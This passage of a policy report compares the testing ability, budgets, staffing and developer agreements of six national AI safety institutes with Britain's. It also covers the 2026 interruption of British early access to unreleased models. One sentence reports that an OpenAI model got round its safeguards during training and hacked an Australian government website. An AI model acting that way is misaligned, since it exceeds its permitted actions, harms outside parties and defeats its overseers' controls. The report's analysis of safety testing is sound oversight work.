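| Singapore | Co-led and ran tests | Led the language part and ran its tests | Led the fraud and leaks part and ran its tests |
| Japan | None documented | Co-led the language part and ran its own tests in Japanese | Translated, checked and analysed results |
| France | None documented | Supplied a hacking benchmark and judged French answers | Ran its own version of the test and contributed tasks |
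| South Korea | None documented | Judged Korean answers | Ran models of different sizes and settings |
| Canada | None documented | Translated and judged Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and judged Farsi, analysed hacking records |
| India | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |

The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of the other institutes, so a blank does not prove that an institute did nothing. The sources conflict on Japan's role in the agent exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names Japan as a third leader, but the joint report names only Singapore and the UK.

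France's institute, INESIA, was slow to publish under its own name but not especially slow to start testing, so its record is better than the news coverage suggests. By July 2025, less than six months after INESIA's launch, French evaluators had run a model on their own computers and published the method. The publications that Boursorama described as the institute's first came 17 months later.

In early 2025 South Korea's staff judged answers that Singapore had produced, and by July they were running models themselves. They found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception that they could not explain.

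As far as the reports show, Canada did not run a model in any of the exercises. Its reviewers did careful work, and the *Waste Land* example is one of the most useful in the language report. But judging answers in Farsi does not teach an institute to set up a test, so Canada's place at level 2 on the scale of testing ability looks too high. Adan and colleagues compare its position to Kenya's, a much poorer country, and note that the documents do not show whether Canada chose this role.

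India could have gained more than most from joining. The members tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute, and these were among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable.

The small institutes gained practice and a better sense of how tests go wrong, but their governments learned much less about particular models. All the published results of the agent exercise are anonymous, so a ministry cannot use them to decide which agent its staff should avoid. This is a problem for the sharing view, since shared tests can replace national ones only if governments can act on the results.

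The pilot and language exercises and the hacking part of the agent exercise all used models that were already public. The closed model in the fraud tests has no public name, but nothing in the report suggests that it was unreleased. Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, although it attended the network's meeting that month, according to Australia's Department of Industry.

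### Japan and South Korea compare notes

Two members can also work together without the other eight. About 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The Japanese side explained its project to build benchmarks for generative AI in Japan, in which separate groups work on subjects such as bias, misinformation, jailbreaks and agents. The South Koreans presented their work on red-teaming models that accept images or sound as well as text.

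Both sides need tests in languages that American developers may neglect, so they have good reason to cooperate. For now the workshop is a promising contact between engineers, but the two sides announced no joint test and signed no agreement.

The same newspaper mentions that Japan's institute measured how well AI models could write code for cyberattacks. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 out of 16 points, and the open model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. This evaluation is the best evidence so far that the institute has moved beyond writing guidance. It is at least level 2 work, and would be level 3 if the institute's staff built the test themselves.

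### What the agreements permit

Four of the six countries are known to have agreements with AI developers.

| Country | Developer | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Anthropic | October 2025 | Sharing evaluation methods, developing tools and benchmarks, discussing trends |
| Japan | OpenAI | May 2026 | Cooperation, with few public details |
| South Korea | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | 2026 | Cooperation, including joint tests in Korean with OpenAI |
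| Singapore | Microsoft | June 2026 | Looking for ways to get access to frontier models for testing |
| Singapore | Anthropic | October 2026 | Model evaluation and incident response, among other things |
| Canada | Cohere | – | Safety research and testing |

The French and Indian institutes may have agreements that they have not publicised. The French institute works under a defence secretariat, which may prefer not to announce such agreements.

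Japan's memorandum with Anthropic shows how little an agreement can commit a developer to, even when both sides clearly value it. Anthropic's chief executive visited Prime Minister Takaichi on the day of the signing, but the main terms listed by Japan's Cabinet Office cover information, tools and discussion, not access to unreleased models. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office still listed testing new products from companies with such memorandums as future work.

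No agreement in the table is known to have led to a pre-release test. For Japan, the evidence is the country's own plan. Anthropic's head of policy for the region said that Singapore gets no priority access, and the director of South Korea's institute still described early access as an unsolved problem in November 2026. For Canada, the only evidence is the lack of any announcement, and its agreement is with a developer whose models are not at the frontier.

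Governments became keener to get early access to models after Anthropic's Mythos showed how good AI had become at hacking. In June 2026 Japan published a draft of its new AI plan, which promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, partly because of models like Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. But none of the six institutes is publicly known to have evaluated Mythos or another restricted model before its release.

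Outside evaluators who receive a finished model shortly before release are too late to prevent harm it causes during training. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

### Thirty staff and US$10 million

The American institute won agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, even though it did not have the most staff or money. In 2024 it had about 30 staff and US$10 million (roughly £7.5 million). This funding was four times the supplementary budget Japan's institute received that year, but not much more than the South Korean and Singaporean institutes had in 2026. According to CSIS, Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director at the time, said that all the leading developers had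 promised to work with it on such tests.

Location is the simplest explanation. Most of the leading developers are American, and their own government could regulate them, buy from them or restrict their exports. The companies also wanted the US institute to last, and in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress to establish it in law. They had no comparable interest in the future of the South Korean or Canadian institutes.

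The American institute was small but skilled, having hired researchers as prominent as Paul Christiano, so skill is a more likely explanation than size. This also weakens the case for a British-sized budget, because 30 well-chosen people could be enough.

Britain's institute is the main example of a foreign institute with early access, and it is also the most capable. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October 2026 that the UK was the best in the world at testing AI. But Britain also had an early start, close ties with Washington and the headquarters of Google DeepMind, so it is unclear from its record which of these advantages persuaded developers.

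A country with excellent evaluators and no special tie to the United States would be a better test. France comes closest among the six, at least in hacking, and has no known access to unreleased American models. South Korea and Singapore have too few evaluators for their lack of access to be strong evidence either way.

### Seventeen days without early access

The dispute over British access in autumn 2026 is the strongest evidence that testing capacity alone does not secure access to unreleased models. In late September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, although the testers' skills had not changed. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

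Kommersant (2026), in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, reported that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and that the companies did not object to the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If the first refusal came before the White House's request, Anthropic may also have had reasons of its own.

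The interruption lasted 17 days. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. He added that it had access to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was then holding back from the public over safety concerns.

The reversal let the developers share their models with Britain again but did not require them to. The US government also kept the influence it had built up over the year, and in Britain's case it had only needed to make a request. By July, the month after it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

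The six countries are more exposed than Britain to decisions like these. Britain's prime minister could raise the issue with a close ally, and its institute had done good work for years. An institute whose memorandum covers only methods and tools would have had no early access to lose and little bargaining power. It could have asked Britain for results, but the British institute could not count on having early results to share during those 17 days.

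## The six institutes side by side

No public record shows any of the six institutes testing a frontier model before its release, so they differ only on the first three levels of testing ability. South Korea, Singapore and France have reached level 3, which means they build and run their own tests. A larger budget does not always mean greater testing ability. South Korea's institute has a smaller budget than Canada's, and Japan's has the largest budget of the six but only recently began testing models on its own.

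### Staff, budgets and testing ability

The table compares the six institutes with Britain's as of early December 2026. Official figures come from a government or an institute, and reported ones from journalists or other outsiders. Planned figures are targets, or money that a government has promised or set aside. A dash marks a missing figure and does not imply that the government keeps it secret.

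| Country | Months since founding | Total staff | Evaluators | Budget per year | Highest level | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 34 | 31 (official) | – | £14.7 million (planned) | 2 | Early 2025 |
| Singapore | 30 | 32 (official) | About 7 (estimate) | £5.8 million (official) | 3 | Early 2025 |
| Canada | 24 | – | – | £5.4 million (official) | 1 | – |
| South Korea | 24 | At least 30 (planned) | 6 (reported) | £4.8 million (reported) | 3 | June 2026 |
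| India | 22 | – | – | £0.3 million (planned) | 1 | – |
| France | 22 | – | – | £6.3 million (planned) | 3 | July 2025 |
| UK | 37 | More than 200 (reported) | More than 100 technical staff (official) | £60 million (planned) | 4 | September 2024 |

The levels are judgements based on published work. Each date is that of the first firm evidence, so an institute may have reached its level earlier. The evidence for Britain is the September 2024 briefing by the Centre for Future Generations, which lists tests before release among the institute's activities. Singapore's staff figure of 32 counts everyone on the university's web page, many of whom work on other subjects.

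Japan's institute did level 2 work in the joint language exercise of early 2025, although Japan's Cabinet Office later concluded that the institute could not run evaluations itself. Singapore led that exercise, and an institute can run part of such a test without having the staff and computers to test the next model alone. Canada is at level 1 because other institutes ran the models in the two joint exercises where its reviewers judged answers. Canada's National Research Council may have done more in its benchmark projects.

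The number of models tested would be a poor substitute for these levels. DSIT (2026), the annual report of Britain's science department, says the British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. South Korea's institute had tested 42 models by April 2026 with about a seventeenth as many technical staff, so British evaluators probably spent far longer on each model.

### Converting the budgets

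The governments announced their budgets in different currencies and for different periods, so we can compare them by converting each to pounds per year. Canada's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, or £5.4 million at C$1.85 to the pound. Canada's gross domestic product (GDP) is about US$2.3 trillion, so the budget is about £2.30 a year for every US$1 million of GDP.

| Country | Sum | Years | Rate for £1 | Per year | GDP | Per US$1 million of GDP |
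|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion | 3 (assumed) | ¥200 | £14.7 million | US$4.3 trillion | £3.40 |
| France | €36 million | 5 (assumed) | €1.14 | £6.3 million | US$3.4 trillion | £1.90 |
| Singapore | S$50 million | 5 | S$1.72 | £5.8 million | US$0.6 trillion | £9.70 |
| Canada | C$50 million | 5 | C$1.85 | £5.4 million | US$2.3 trillion | £2.30 |
| South Korea | ₩8.9 billion | 1 | ₩1,840 | £4.8 million | US$1.9 trillion | £2.50 |
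| India | ₹200 million | 5 (assumed) | ₹120 | £0.3 million | US$4.1 trillion | £0.10 |
| UK | £60 million | 1 | – | £60 million | US$4.0 trillion | £15.00 |

The yen rate is the one the Cabinet Office used in April 2026. The won rate comes from the budget comparison that a South Korean lawmaker released in September. The other exchange rates are rounded values for 2026, not rates for a particular day, and the GDP figures are rounded estimates for 2025. The pound figures for France, Singapore, Canada and South Korea are so close that their order means little.

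When the ranking is adjusted for the size of each country's economy, Singapore moves from third place to first, at about two-thirds of the British rate. France falls from second to fifth, and South Korea rises from fifth to third. This ranking is a better guide to how much effort a government is making than to what its institute can do, because testing a model takes about the same amount of computing regardless of the size of the economy.

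The annual budget figures depend more on the assumed spending periods than on the exchange rates. If Japan spent its ¥8.8 billion in one year, its annual budget would be £44 million, narrowly overtaking Singapore's even relative to GDP. The South Korean comparison reported by 김 set Japan's supplementary money, converted to more than ₩80 billion, beside South Korea's ₩8.9 billion for a single year. That makes Japan's budget look nine times as large, but the ratio falls to about three if the money has to last three years. Canada's figure would double to £10.8 million if its second C$50 million is new money for another five years.

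The £66 million usually given as Britain's budget covers only 2025/26. DSIT (2025), the science department's research spending plan, lists that amount followed by £60 million for each of the next four years, and describes the funding as money to maintain current operations. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 would raise the annual figure to £90 million if spread over four years. Britain would then spend about six times as much a year as Japan, up from four times.

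### Britain at 12 and 24 months

Comparing the institutes at the same age removes some of Britain's advantage from starting first.

| Country | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Level 4 | Level 4, more than 200 staff, 90 of them specialists |
| Japan | Level 2 in a joint test, about 30 staff | Level 2 in joint tests, 31 staff |
| Singapore | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Canada | Level 1 | Level 1 |
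| South Korea | At least level 2 | Level 3, 6 evaluators |
| France | Level 3 | Due in January 2027 |
| India | Level 1 | Due in January 2027 |

The staff counts are from within two months of each institute's second anniversary. There is no firm count for Britain at 12 months.

At 12 months, Singapore and France were one level below Britain, but the difference in staff is much larger. At about 24 months, Japan had 15% of Britain's total staff, and South Korea had one evaluator for every 15 British specialists. France and India are still a few weeks short of 24 months, but at 22 months neither was close to testing frontier models before release.

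Britain's 12-month result looks better than it should because its taskforce received funding seven months before the institute opened. The Centre for Future Generations found that 81 days after appointing its leader in June 2023, the taskforce had hired people with over 50 years of combined technical experience at frontier laboratories. If the count starts when the taskforce received funding, Britain's first 12 months ended in April 2024, before there was firm evidence of its pre-release tests. South Korea and France both began testing within six months of opening, though they could draw on existing organisations.

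Comparing institutes at the same age also means comparing them in different years, when the models they tested were different. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said that 12 months was "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported. South Korea's institute reached each age a year after Britain's, so by his count its evaluators faced models three generations newer. They could use free software that the British had written, but they also had to test agents that could act on their own for much longer than earlier ones.

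### Six possible explanations

**Budget** is a better guide to how many evaluators an institute has than to whether it has any. Britain has about £600,000 a year for each member of its technical staff and South Korea about £800,000 for each evaluator, so the sizes of their teams are roughly proportional to their budgets. Among the six, Japan best fits the idea that budget determines testing ability. Its institute mostly wrote guides until its budget rose, then ran its cyberattack test within a year. South Korea fits worst, because it reached level 3 on a smaller budget than Canada, which did not reach that level.

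The type of host fits the levels better. The three institutes at level 3 are either inside research organisations or made up largely of technical bodies, while the Canadian and Indian institutes are inside ministries. South Korea fits this pattern best, since its new institute began testing almost at once inside a large laboratory. Japan fits it least, because its institute rarely tested anything even though the host agency has technical staff and works on cybersecurity. Britain also built its institute inside a ministry, so a research host is not essential.

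France and Singapore made their institutes from existing bodies and reached level 3, while Japan, which the Centre for Future Generations counted among the new institutes, fell behind them. The six therefore don't fit the pattern the think tank observed in 2024, when institutes built from scratch, like Britain's, seemed to be moving faster than those made from existing bodies.

The effect of **earlier foundations** is hard to separate from that of the type of host, but Canada shows the difference. It had three well-known AI institutes and a national research organisation, yet its safety institute runs no models that we know of. Earlier foundations therefore explain Canada's case worst and fit Singapore's best, because Singapore's institute inherited researchers, a grant and testing software. Laboratories help a safety institute much more when it can direct some of their work.

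The evidence that **hiring freedom** affects testing ability is thinner. Japan supports the link most, since its institute named limits on civil servants' pay as an obstacle and was still looking for researchers after its budget had grown. South Korea supports it least, because its institute built its own tests despite having no independent authority over personnel.

Another South Korean body's experience suggests that civil service pay can make recruitment harder. iNews24 (2026) reported in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"* that a science ministry unit hiring AI specialists to build public services advertised 26 posts and chose 11 people, but 4 withdrew, so it expected to fill only 7. The normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts was below ₩100 million (about £54,000), while Britain's institute can pay up to £145,000. South Korea's safety institute may have different pay rules, because it belongs to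 a research organisation and the unit hires civil servants directly. Still, the case shows why a larger budget might not bring in evaluators quickly if the pay rules stayed the same.

Japan is also the best case for **political backing**, because the Prime Minister's call for 200 staff came with the ¥8.8 billion. India is the worst, because it helped lead two global AI summits but its institute has published no tests. Part of the difficulty is that a government can support AI without giving the same support to testing it. According to 박, South Korea's proposed 2027 budget would raise spending on AI performance and infrastructure by 116% and spending on safety by 36%.

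**Nearness to frontier developers** can explain only access to unreleased models, which none of the six institutes is known to have. France fits this explanation best, because it can build demanding hacking tests but has no leading American developer on its territory and no known access to unreleased American models. Singapore fits worst if nearness includes commercial ties, because its sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic and this did not bring priority access.

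A British minister gave a different explanation in a Lords debate (Hansard), saying the institute has early access because it is "very well respected by developers". Respect may well be necessary, but it did not prevent the 17-day interruption in autumn 2026.

The type of host therefore fits the six institutes' records best, though budget does better once we compare them with Britain. South Korea, Singapore and France most clearly share one feature: each had people, in the institute or one of its member bodies, whose job was to run models. This nearly restates the result, since an institute without such people cannot test much, but it is still useful to know because Canada could have afforded a few of them.

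### How much six cases can show

Six cases are too few to separate six explanations. Even if each explanation were just yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the second wave contains at most six of them. One more institute could change the ranking of explanations. If a second ministry office ran demanding tests, as Britain's did, the type of host would look much less important.

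The causes of progress also tend to occur together. Japan's institute got its money, its secondment plan and the Prime Minister's attention at about the same time, so any of these could explain later progress. Singapore had a research host, earlier work and a supportive agency before it had an institute.

Some governments also disclose much more than others. We know that South Korea has six evaluators only because a lawmaker asked, and lawmakers in Canada or France might have obtained equally low figures, or better ones, by asking. A level based on public work is therefore a minimum. France is more likely than Singapore to be above its assigned level, because its institute works under a defence secretariat, while Singapore publishes a lot.

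The need for testing could also explain the funding, since a government that already intends to use test results has good reason to fund an institute and give it clear tasks. South Korea's science ministry needed someone to evaluate the models in its own development programme, and France's defence secretariat had a use for tests of models' hacking ability. If those needs came first, a government that copied the budget without a use for the results might get more guidance but no more testing.

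The same problem applies to the type of host. A ministry that wants testing done will tend to place its institute near people who can do it, while one that mainly wants a representative at international meetings may prefer an office of its own. Canada's ministry gave its office a coordinating role, so the lack of evaluators there may reflect what the government wanted in 2024 as much as any weakness in the design.

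### Which were coordinating offices by late 2026

Canada and India still had coordinating offices. The other four countries did not, though Japan and France are close calls.

Canada's institute is a borderline case of a coordinating office because the National Research Council carries out government-chosen projects, some of them on evaluation. If council staff regularly tested new models for the institute, it would no longer be a coordinating office. So far, the institute's public record consists mostly of grants, research agendas, advice and assessments of other institutes' tests.

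We have less evidence about India. Its hub has no evaluators that we know of. One of its partners may have finished a good test by now, but that alone would not enable the hub to order another.

Japan's institute was a coordinating office until at least April 2026 but probably no longer was one by October. The evidence is its new evaluation team and its cyberattack test of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. This judgement would change if contractors had run the test and the institute had only published the scores. The American institute had already evaluated GLM-5.2 in July, according to 김.

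South Korea's institute is the most clearly not a coordinating office, because it employs people to run models, though it is small. Singapore's is a fairly clear case too, because the university's researchers build and run tests, while the government agency that leads the institute often convenes people and writes many guides.

France's institute has no legal status and no employees of its own. It is made up of four member bodies, whereas India's partners are outside organisations that join individual projects. The French members' evaluators have run tests under the institute's name, so it is more than a coordinating office, but it would be only a committee if they returned to their other work.
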